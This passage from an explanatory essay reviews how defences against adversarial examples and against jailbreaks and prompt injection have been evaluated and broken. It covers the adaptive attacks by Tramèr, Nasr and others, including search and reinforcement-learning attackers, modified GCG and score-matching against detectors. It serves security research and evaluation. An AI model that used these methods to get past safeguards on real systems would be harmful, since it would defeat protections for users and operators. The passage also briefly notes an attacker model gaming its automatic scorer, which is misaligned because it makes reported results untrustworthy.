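In 2018 the outsiders needed new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues write that this time they used only well-known tools, so the defences' developers could have built the same attacks. They attribute the failures to the developers' testing methods.

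The error-correcting defence combined several networks and passed their outputs through an unnecessary chain of exponentials and logarithms, which made the gradients too unstable to be useful. The attackers removed the chain, used a better-behaved loss and repeated the attack from several starting points. The authors had taken the fall in accuracy under larger alterations as evidence against this kind of fault. But their classifier still scored nearly 40% when the attacker could move every pixel by half its range, and no classifier can really be that robust, because such a change is enough to turn any image into uniform grey.

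In the defence with class-by-class detectors, a classifier proposed a label, and a separate detector for that label then accepted or rejected the image. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence's authors had done everything right and at first expected it to hold. But the authors' own attack had a flawed objective. After fooling the classifier, it raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest, although only the detector for the proposed label mattered, so it could score well on its objective and still fail. The new attack tried each wrong label in turn, fooling the classifier into giving that label and then working only on that label's detector. Doubling the steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point, which is some reason to think that the defence's true accuracy under attack is near 11%.

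Authors also often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required. ME-Net's evaluation used the smooth-substitute trick from the 2018 study, but ME-Net also draws a new random mask for every image, and the attack did not average over the masks. Tramèr and colleagues give an informal rule that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. Surviving an attack adapted to an earlier defence therefore shows not much more about robustness than surviving a static attack.

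Some attacks were too complicated to work. One detector accepted an image only if its label stayed the same under random noise but changed after a few attack steps, since natural images tend to pass both checks. The attack in the detector's own paper combined four terms into a single objective, with little to balance them. Its version of PGD also left out the sign function, so the steps became tiny whenever the classifier was confident. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial example, then moved it back towards the original image, using binary search to find a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

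Other authors tested their defences by attacking only part of the system. One defence compressed an image and reconstructed it before classification. Its authors made adversarial examples for the bare classifier and showed that compression removed their effect. When Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels on MNIST, compared with about 15 for a classifier with no defence.

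Too little computing power was most of the explanation for the diverse ensemble, although Croce and Hein's results count against it as a general explanation. The ensemble's authors had run PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. The outsiders eliminated the remaining accuracy with repeated attempts and a second kind of attack.

### k-Winners-Take-All

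Most defences in the 2018 study had obfuscated their gradients by accident, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to destroy the gradient in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They replaced ReLU, the function that sets negative outputs to zero after each layer of an ordinary network, with one that keeps only the layer's *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and *k* is 2. The next layer receives 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0, which may lead to a very different result. With thousands of outputs and many layers, almost any small change to the image causes such a jump.

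They knew about the 2018 study and argued that their design was different. They knew of no smooth function that could stand in for theirs, and argued that if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer. They tested the network with PGD and three other gradient-based attacks. They also tried a black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on other networks, because it would be a warning sign if this did better than a white-box attack. They found that it did not. With ordinary training, the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.1%, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLU. With training on adversarial examples, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%.

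Tramèr and colleagues objected that every white-box attack in the paper relied on the gradients that the defence was designed to ruin. They also considered the black-box attacks weak, because separately trained networks can differ a lot internally. They estimated that even the best attacks that transfer from one network to another usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can hardly disprove a claim of 50%.

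They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. Plotting the loss near a test image showed why. The loss stayed roughly flat over very small distances, with jumps in between. The gradient described the flat stretches correctly but contained no information about the jumps, which made up nearly all of the change in loss.

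The attackers solved this by estimating the average slope of the loss over a wider area around the image. At each step, they used 20,000 random alterations about as large as the permitted limit, so that the jumps averaged out. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one trained on adversarial examples. The attack needed a lot of computing, roughly two million evaluations of the network per image, but the threat model put no limit on computing, and ten times as many steps of ordinary PGD had not been enough.

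### The Odds detector

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. If someone alters a picture of a dog until the classifier labels it "cat", a little random noise should push the scores back towards "dog", whereas noise should do little to a real picture of a cat. Let *z<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) be the classifier's score for class *i*, *y* the class it predicts, and δ random noise. Leaving out a rescaling step, the detector computes

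$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \big[z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

for every other class *i*. The first bracket is the lead of the predicted class over class *i*, and the second is its average lead after adding noise. The statistic is therefore the amount of the lead that noise destroys. The detector rejects the image if the loss is above a threshold for any class, and the designers set the thresholds so that about 1% of natural images fail.

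Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99% of PGD's adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. They also tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise, which did better than plain PGD but still had a low success rate. The version that Tramèr and colleagues later attacked had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%.

The fault is easiest to see with numbers. The scores below are invented, and the threshold might be 3.

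| Image that the classifier labels "cat" | Lead over "dog" | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cat | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog altered by PGD | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Dog altered as little as possible | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| Dog altered by PGD with averaging over noise | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Dog altered to match a real cat's scores | 6 | 4 | 2 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier has made its mistake, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead that noise mostly destroys. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past the border between the two classes, where noise easily pushes the image back. Averaging over noise makes the lead more resistant to noise but leaves it far too large. The detector catches all three attacks for different reasons, and a designer who tried them in turn could easily conclude that adversarial examples are fragile by nature.

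A successful attack has to produce an image whose lead is no larger, and no more fragile, than a natural image's. Tramèr and colleagues chose a natural image *x<sub>t</sub>* from another class and used PGD to bring the altered image's scores as close as possible to those of *x<sub>t</sub>*, by minimising ‖*z*(*x′*) − *z*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)‖². The attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, although it rejects some natural images by mistake. The designers' averaging technique was sound, but they had applied it to the wrong objective.

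Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. Tramèr and colleagues add that matching scores would probably not work if the detector protected an already robust classifier, but they leave that case open.

### How the defenders responded

Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all 13 defences before publishing and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. This is the attackers' account, but they released their code, so anyone could check it. All 13 defence teams had also made their code available, publicly or on request, compared with three of the ten in 2017.

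In 2018, some defenders commented on the scope of their claims. The designers of the neighbour-distance detector said they had never intended it as a defence. Another group, which had proposed rebuilding images from patches of clean ones, said its method might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how the patching worked. That is a different threat model, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge the point in a footnote.

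A successful attack does not show that the idea behind a defence is worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that it is. They found, for example, that training on damaged images had made the classifier inside ME-Net slightly robust, and they could not get its accuracy below 10%. They conclude that the original tests did not support the original figures.

### Why adversarial training survived

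The two defences that held up in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training. In the version by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, the network learns from altered images instead of clean ones. Training looks for the network weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

where δ is now the alteration and ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any pixel. For each batch of images, PGD looks for the alterations that do most damage (the inner maximum), and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network labels those images correctly (the outer minimum).

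Athalye and colleagues fooled this network on many images but could not reduce its accuracy below what its authors had claimed. With perturbations limited to 0.031, or about 8/255, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They give two reasons to believe the result. The method does not hide the gradient, so a gradient-based attack is a fair test, and its authors had already run all the checks that reveal obfuscated gradients.

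The attackers had also just broken seven defences at the same conference, so they were unlikely to miss a flaw of that kind, although their record is weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw. Mądry commented on a draft of the 2018 study and co-authored the 2020 one.

The other surviving defence was trained partly on adversarial examples from a single-step attack, which needs less computation. At half the limit, it kept only about 15% accuracy, while Mądry's version kept over 70%. Its claims held up despite this low accuracy because its authors had tested it with a strong attack and claimed no more than they found.

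Several defences made adversarial training worse because they severely weakened the attack used in training. Under outsiders' attacks, the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. ME-Net fell from 50% to 32%, while the same type of network with plain adversarial training keeps over 40%. k-Winners-Take-All ended at 0.16%. In each case, the authors trained the network against the weakened attack, so it learned to resist that attack but stayed vulnerable to better ones. They then used much the same attack to measure the result.

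Even with a good inner attack, adversarial training has limits. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives little protection when the attacker measures changes differently, for instance by their total size, and that the method had proved hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The 47% figure is for one network from 2018 and doesn't indicate how well adversarially trained classifiers do today. An attacker with full access to that network could still leave it misclassifying more than half of the test images.

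## Have defences of language models fared better?

Defences of language models have so far fared little better than those of image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past all of them, most in over 90% of test cases. Most of the original tests had found that attacks succeeded at rates near zero. The study came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference.

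Language-model defences are also harder to test. Someone attacking an image classifier can start with PGD, which takes little compute and is usually strong. Rando and colleagues explain that text has no equivalent, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so a gradient is a poor guide to which word to try next. There is also no agreed limit on how much an attacker may write, like the 8/255 limit for pixels, and people still find attacks that automated methods miss. The usual algorithm for text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's parameters and replaces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the earlier formula, an off-the-shelf attack on a language-model defence probably has a high *m*, so surviving it should raise confidence in the defence very little.

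### Twelve defences of four kinds

Prompting defences change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a protective prompt that an algorithm has tuned against known attacks.

Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign do it for prompt injection. *StruQ* (2024), by Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and colleagues, describes a model that learns to ignore any instruction in the part of its input marked as data. A small program removes counterfeit markers from incoming text.

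Filters are separate classifiers that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four of them: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The last family relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it, and the defence rejects the text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the text it read, not from the user.

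### The attacks

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them by how close they come to the goal, selects the best, and updates the candidates or the way of producing them. Nasr and colleagues carried out this loop in four ways, none of them fundamentally new. The first used gradients. The second used reinforcement learning, which adjusted an attacking language model's parameters according to the scores. In the third, a language model revised the better candidates from a stored pool. In the fourth, people carried out the steps themselves in the online contest, and they beat every challenge.

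The attacks had different levels of access. The gradient attack, used only on RPO, requires access to the whole model. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the defended system's answers and a score based partly on the probabilities the model gave to the attacker's target text. It also received the methods section of each defence's paper, in line with Kerckhoffs's rule. Against the filters, the search attack received the filter's confidence score as well as its decision.

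Nasr and colleagues deliberately set generous budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The search attack could query the system up to 800 times per case but usually needed far fewer queries. In the cases where it succeeded against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

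### The results

Six of the defences have an earlier or static result to compare with the new one. Some of these results come from the defences' designers, and others from static attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran.

| Defence | Earlier or static test | Result | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | Designers, static attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Re-testers, static attacks | as low as 1% | over 95% |
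| StruQ | Designers, GCG | 58% | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | Designers, adaptive attacks and GCG | detector missed almost no attacks | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON (on Llama 3.3 70B) | Re-testers, static attack | 23% | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers, the two jailbreak defences, fell to the reinforcement-learning attack in 98% and 100% of cases.

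The search attack on AgentDojo ran on the same 80 cases with and without each defence, which allows a direct comparison. The next table gives results for two of the four models that Nasr and colleagues used. The attack figures are the share of cases in which the attacker reached the goal. The static attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
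|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of the same cases. A designer who tested a new defence on that model with only the static attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate even if the defence did nothing.

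The figure of over 95% for the two prompting defences doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini, where the attack succeeded in 47% of cases against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this. The static figure of 1% for these two defences comes from running Spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign, which let through only 5% of the static attacks on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%.

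PIGuard held up better than the other filters. The search attack beat it in 71% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 49% to 64% on the other three models. But an agent with PIGuard completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also stop some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its resistance if tuned to raise fewer false alarms. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary tasks or the attack.

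The search attack on MELON succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Knowing the design raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, but a capable search that treated the defended agent as a black box accounted for most of the attack's success.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues varied the attack and the benchmark from one defence to another. They used fairly small samples and ran the search attack once per case, although its results vary a good deal from run to run. They tested Data Sentinel on only two tasks, detecting spam and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

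Automatic scoring also caused problems. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score in a way that had little to do with whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand because counting such tricks would have made the success rates meaningless. Another problem with jailbreak tests is that the judge is often a language model. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.

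Unlike Tramèr and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues do not report asking the designers to confirm that their defences had been broken, so their account gives only the attackers' side. They concede that filters take few resources to add and can stop unsophisticated attackers.

They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, since the design of these defences rules out most of the attacks they had chosen. Progent, which enforces rules outside the model, withstood a small adaptive re-test by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

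### Why the original figures were so low

Other re-evaluations from 2025 help distinguish three faults in the original tests: attacks that did not adapt, attacker goals that were too narrow, and search algorithms that were too weak.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, measured the effect of adaptation most directly. They built eight known types of defence themselves, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and further training. They then attacked two small agents, based on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, in 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. They had full access to the agents and the defences. Every defence failed in more than half of the cases. For two of the defences, they also ran attacks optimised against an agent with no defence.

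| Defence | Agent | Attack optimised without the defence | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting text that a language model finds improbable | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Rejecting text that a language model finds improbable | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing incoming text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing incoming text | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

The same people ran both attacks on the same cases, so adaptation probably accounts for most of the difference. For paraphrasing on the Llama agent, a tester who used only the unadapted attack would have reported 8% instead of 54%. Google used this kind of replay as a first test of defences for Gemini 2.0, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) clearly labels it non-adaptive.

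Zhan and colleagues' results have limits. With no defence, plain injected instructions succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than that against most of the defences, but this doesn't mean the defences made the agents weaker, because only the adaptive attacks were optimised. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and did not measure how much it interfered with ordinary work. They also used their own versions of general techniques, so their figures don't correct any particular designer's published result.

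The original tests of StruQ and its successor SecAlign had a different fault, in that they mostly checked whether injected text could make the model print one fixed phrase. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, downloaded the released models and gave the attacker many goals. They took these from two benchmarks, one of seven language tasks, such as summarising and detecting spam, and the other of multiple-choice exam questions. They ran GCG unchanged and then adapted it to the way both defences separate instructions from data. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the model carried out the attacker's task.

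| Defence | Earlier GCG result, as Jia and colleagues cite it | Unchanged GCG with varied goals (language tasks / exam questions) | Adapted GCG with varied goals (language tasks / exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

The low starting figure for StruQ probably comes from a different base model than the one its designers used when they measured 58%. In three of the four comparisons, most of the increase came before Jia and colleagues adapted the attack. The wider range of goals is the most likely reason, although the two tests may have differed in other ways. Jia and colleagues also ran GCG on only 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other.

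They also found that a hand-written attack from earlier work, neither adapted nor optimised, scored 0.68 and 0.75 against GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had trained that model to give its developers' and users' instructions priority over injected ones. The scores are for the released model as a whole, so they don't show how much this training had helped.

Jia and colleagues objected to the measure of success used for detectors. A common measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text, so 1 is perfect. PromptGuard scored 0.92 on one of their benchmarks, but at the threshold it actually used, it flagged 89% of harmless texts. Another detector, Attention Tracker, scored 1.00 on both benchmarks. It missed none of the hand-written attacks on one benchmark but 69% on the other. Against adaptive attacks, it missed between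 66% and 96% on the first benchmark and all of them on the second.

SecAlign's designers tested their own defence with optimised attacks. In *SecAlign* (2024), they reported that these attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often as they did against StruQ. They took this as a hint that "LLMs secure against prompt injections may be possible", in contrast to the long struggle to defend image classifiers.

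Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, examined why GCG had failed. They compared it with a version that picked candidate tokens without using the gradient. On average the two made almost the same progress, so the gradient was contributing very little. This problem resembles the obfuscated gradients of 2018, although here much of the difficulty may come from searching over text rather than from the defence.

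Pandya and colleagues then used a different objective, based on the model's internal workings. They tested their attack on models supplied by SecAlign's designers, using the designers' own test method, and it succeeded in 75% of cases on Mistral and 57% on Llama 3. The attacker could add up to 25 tokens, compared with 20 in the original tests, and could also put them before the injected instruction. With up to 35 tokens, the success rate reached 80%, and even GCG began to break both defences.

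The larger budget is a fair test, even if it goes beyond the original threat model. The 20-token limit was only a setting in the test, and an attacker who controls a web page or an email can write as much as they like, so a defence that holds only up to 20 tokens offers little practical protection. A defender of an image classifier would have more reason to object to a larger budget, because a limit on pixel changes roughly stands for an alteration that people won't notice.

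It is harder to justify assuming that the attacker knows the whole prompt, including the user's request. Pandya and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, but StruQ's and SecAlign's designers had assumed it too.

### Was authorship the problem?

These re-tests show less about the effect of authorship than the headline figures suggest. Outsiders had often written the static attacks that designers relied on, and an independent tester who ran them would have been misled in the same way. When Nasr and colleagues ran one, it succeeded in 5% of cases against Meta SecAlign, close to the designers' 2%, and in none against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their independence made no difference until they also adapted the attack.

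The effect of authorship can be seen only where designers adapted their attacks and still found nothing. Data Sentinel is the clearest case among the 12. Its designers trained the detector against attacks that adapted to it, much as adversarial training does for image classifiers, and then tested it with hand-written adaptive attacks and with GCG. It caught almost all of them. But the reinforcement-learning attack made the protected model do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

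That attack's early proposals all failed, and its score rose sharply only after it found a few that partly worked. A designer who had stopped testing before then would have concluded that the defence was robust. The other defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked with this method gave way more gradually, so a short test would have been more likely to show a weakness.

Data Sentinel's five designers (Yupei Liu, Yuqi Jia, Jinyuan Jia, Dawn Song and Neil Gong) also worked on Jia and colleagues' re-evaluation, in which they broke other people's defences with adaptive attacks and urged designers to make a "best-effort attempt" to do the same to their own. This is close to the missing experiment in which the same people attack both their own defence and someone else's, and it fits the idea that they were better at finding other people's mistakes. But it's one case without a control, and the five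 designers might have broken Data Sentinel themselves if they had used the outsiders' method, which was stronger than GCG.

StruQ is a counterexample, since its designers did find a serious weakness in their own defence. Hand-written attacks almost never succeeded, and the defence cut one automated method's success rate from 97% to 9%. But GCG still succeeded 58% of the time. The designers published these results and wrote that their model was "not completely immune". One of them, David Wagner, had helped to break image-classifier defences in 2017 and 2018. Schneier looks for this kind of experience in a designer, but it doesn't guarantee a sound test. Wagner also worked on Meta SecAlign, whose reported attack success rate of 2% later rose to 96%.

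Designers and outsiders also overlap. Nasr and colleagues include Chawin Sitawarin, who had helped to design StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who wrote the web page that they cite for Prompt Sandwiching. So for two of the 12 defences, the team that broke them included someone who had designed or promoted them. The team's different method and aims may have mattered more than the absence of people involved in the original work.

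These studies did not recheck every defence that had been tested with its designers' own adaptive attacks. One they left out is FATH, which uses authentication to tell a user's instructions from injected ones. *FATH* (2024) describes tests with hand-written attacks that assumed full knowledge of the defence. It reports an attack success rate of 0% with GPT-3.5 on one benchmark and a reduced but non-zero rate with Llama 3, and 0% on InjecAgent. This is better evidence than a static test would give, but hand-written attacks had also almost never worked against StruQ, and GCG then succeeded against it more than half the time.

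### Several safeguards at once

Companies often protect a model with several safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of harmful prompts that get past each of two safeguards, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. Each safeguard's failures have a standard deviation of $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. The share that gets past both is then

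$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Suppose each of two safeguards lets through 30% of prompts. If they fail independently (ρ = 0), only 9% of prompts get past both. If their failures are correlated at ρ = 0.6, about 22% do. Knight and Leveson found correlated failures like these in separately written programs.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much the failures of seven safeguards against jailbreaks overlapped. They used 100 harmful requests and mainly an old, weakly protected model, Vicuna-7B, because shared failures can be measured only if the safeguards sometimes fail. An automated search adapted its prompts to each safeguard in turn. With no safeguard, it succeeded for 74% of the requests. A guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers, cut this to 3%. A safeguard that queries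 the model on several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt cut it to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference.

The overlap was harder to interpret. An attacker who adapts will write a different prompt for each safeguard, so comparing the results shows whether the same *requests* get through, while the formula is about whether the same *prompts* do. Some requests also get through more easily than others, which makes any two safeguards look alike. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment could not show that this was because their mechanisms were similar.

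They also attacked the seven safeguards together. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the attack succeeded more often than the separate measurements had implied. The combination also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, not the 60% implied by those measurements.

The guard model's 3% also rose, to 19% of requests, when the attacker was a language model that rewrote its own prompts and used about a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that their test was harder than the safeguard designers' own tests, and that their figures do not correct the original papers. The figures also depend on the model protected. On Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more reliably by itself, the attack succeeded too rarely for a precise estimate of the overlap, and the safeguard that uses scrambled copies no longer reduced the success rate.

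## How well can authors test their own defence?

Authors' tests of their own defences have a poor record, but the people who broke those defences still want authors to do such tests. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend some time trying to break a new defence by hand, because its designers are "often in the best position to find its weaknesses". The designers know which parts were hard to get working and which assumptions they never checked. An outsider has to work this out from a short paper, and sometimes has to rebuild the defence too. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that attacked the ICLR defences in 2018 spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing them.

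Authors can also test a defence before anyone relies on it. Outsiders usually attack after publication, if they attack at all, and by then companies may have installed it. An author who finds a flaw early can repair it or give up the idea. Most flaws found this way are probably never published, so the record of broken defences consists mainly of flaws that authors missed, and we can't tell from it how many they caught. Some designers publish unfavourable results about their own work, as StruQ's designers did.

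### A procedure for authors

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned the faults they had seen in tests of image classifiers into a checklist. They warned against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not. Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues have since added to the advice. Their combined advice is roughly the following procedure.

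Authors first write down what they claim and against whom. For an AI agent, Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who controls at least one source that the agent reads, knows the whole system including the defence, and can keep revising the attack. They also assume that the attacker can't change the model's parameters or the program that enforces the rules, and that the user's own messages are trustworthy. Stating that last assumption shows readers that the test won't cover a user who has been tricked into pasting in malicious text. A threat model shouldn't restrict the attacker's method, though. Carlini and colleagues can think of few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

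The authors then try to break their own defence. They ask which attack could defeat it, why existing attacks might fail, and how to alter them. The attack has to run against the complete system, including any detector and any step that cleans up the input. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting as close as possible to plain gradient descent and adding parts only when the simpler attack fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. They don't think any tool can automate this work. AutoAttack's creators had run it on four of the same 13 defences, and it only partly broke two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

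If the attack fails, the authors need to know whether the defence stopped it or whether it would have failed anyway. They can remove the defence and run the same attack on the rest of the system. If it still fails, the cause is either the attack itself or another part of the system that interferes with it. If the defence adds new random noise to every image, they can use the same noise each time, confirm that the attack now succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness to see whether the success rate falls. They also need to test a new attack on defences that others have already broken, or on a model they have deliberately made insecure. Any attack on an image classifier should eventually succeed every time if there is no limit on how much it can change the image, since it could turn the image into one from another class.

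After these checks, the authors increase the budget until the results level off. A simple method is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack improves. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the usual limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. For language models, the budget is often the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.5, where the attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A tester who allowed one attempt per case would have reported 4.7%, and the figures show no sign of levelling off at a hundred. Even when results do level off, they apply only to the attack tested, as the failure of ordinary PGD against k-Winners-Take-All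 showed.

Authors who test their own defence should report how well the defended system does its ordinary work, and list every attack they tried with its settings, including the attacks that failed. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-copies. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier re-evaluations showed only the final, successful attack, so readers couldn't learn how anyone had found it or what else had failed. They therefore described their own work from the first reading of each paper onwards. Failed attacks matter even more when a defence holds, because they are then the only evidence its authors have. Readers can judge that evidence only if the authors explain why they expected each attack to succeed.

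Finally, authors should release their code, the same trained model they tested, and a simple script that runs the whole defence on one input. For language models, Nasr and colleagues also want an easy way for people to type in attacks themselves. Carlini and colleagues add that re-tests by others would be worth doing even if every author followed all their advice.

The procedure doesn't determine when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the class-by-class detectors to 11% but could not get it to zero. Extra steps and restarts had little effect, and they gave three other reasons for thinking that a better attack would not lower it much further. The defence was simple and gave no sign of hiding its gradients. Without a limit on the alterations, raising a detector's score produced recognisable images of its class, as also happens with other robust models. Their own attack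 was also simple, which left little room for mistakes. These reasons are sensible, but the defence's designers already had the first two, since they had produced the recognisable images themselves, and their accuracy figure was still nearly three times too high. In a second version of the defence, where the detectors also chose the label, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

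### A changed defence needs a new attack

When authors find a flaw in their defence, they may repair it and run the same attack again. If the attack now fails, they have good evidence that the repair stops it, but very little evidence about other flaws.

The same problem comes up whenever researchers test a machine-learning model. They keep some data out of training because a model may do well on examples it has memorised. If they then repeatedly adjust the model to raise its score on the held-out data, the score no longer predicts how the model will do on new data. An attack that has guided the design of a defence is like a test set used for training. Carlini and colleagues make this point about adversarial training, advising authors not to test only with the attack they used in training, even if it was the strongest known, because training has tuned the defence against that attack and some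 other attack is now probably stronger.

With repeated testing, a useless defence can pass by luck. If a team tries 20 variants of an idea that gives no real protection, and each has an independent 10% chance of withstanding the team's attack, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. The team will then publish a variant that survived. A new attack that also fails against 10% of useless variants, but for unrelated reasons, has a 90% chance of breaking the published one.

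Authors can therefore reserve an attack, or a colleague who has not seen the design, until development is over, then freeze the defence and test it once. If the reserved attack succeeds and they repair the defence, they need another attack. Reserved attacks are less representative than reserved test data. A researcher who needs fresh photographs can usually collect a fair sample from the same source, but nobody can draw attacks at random from all possible attacks. Reserving an attack protects against tuning the defence to the test, but the attack may still share the authors' blind spot because they chose it.

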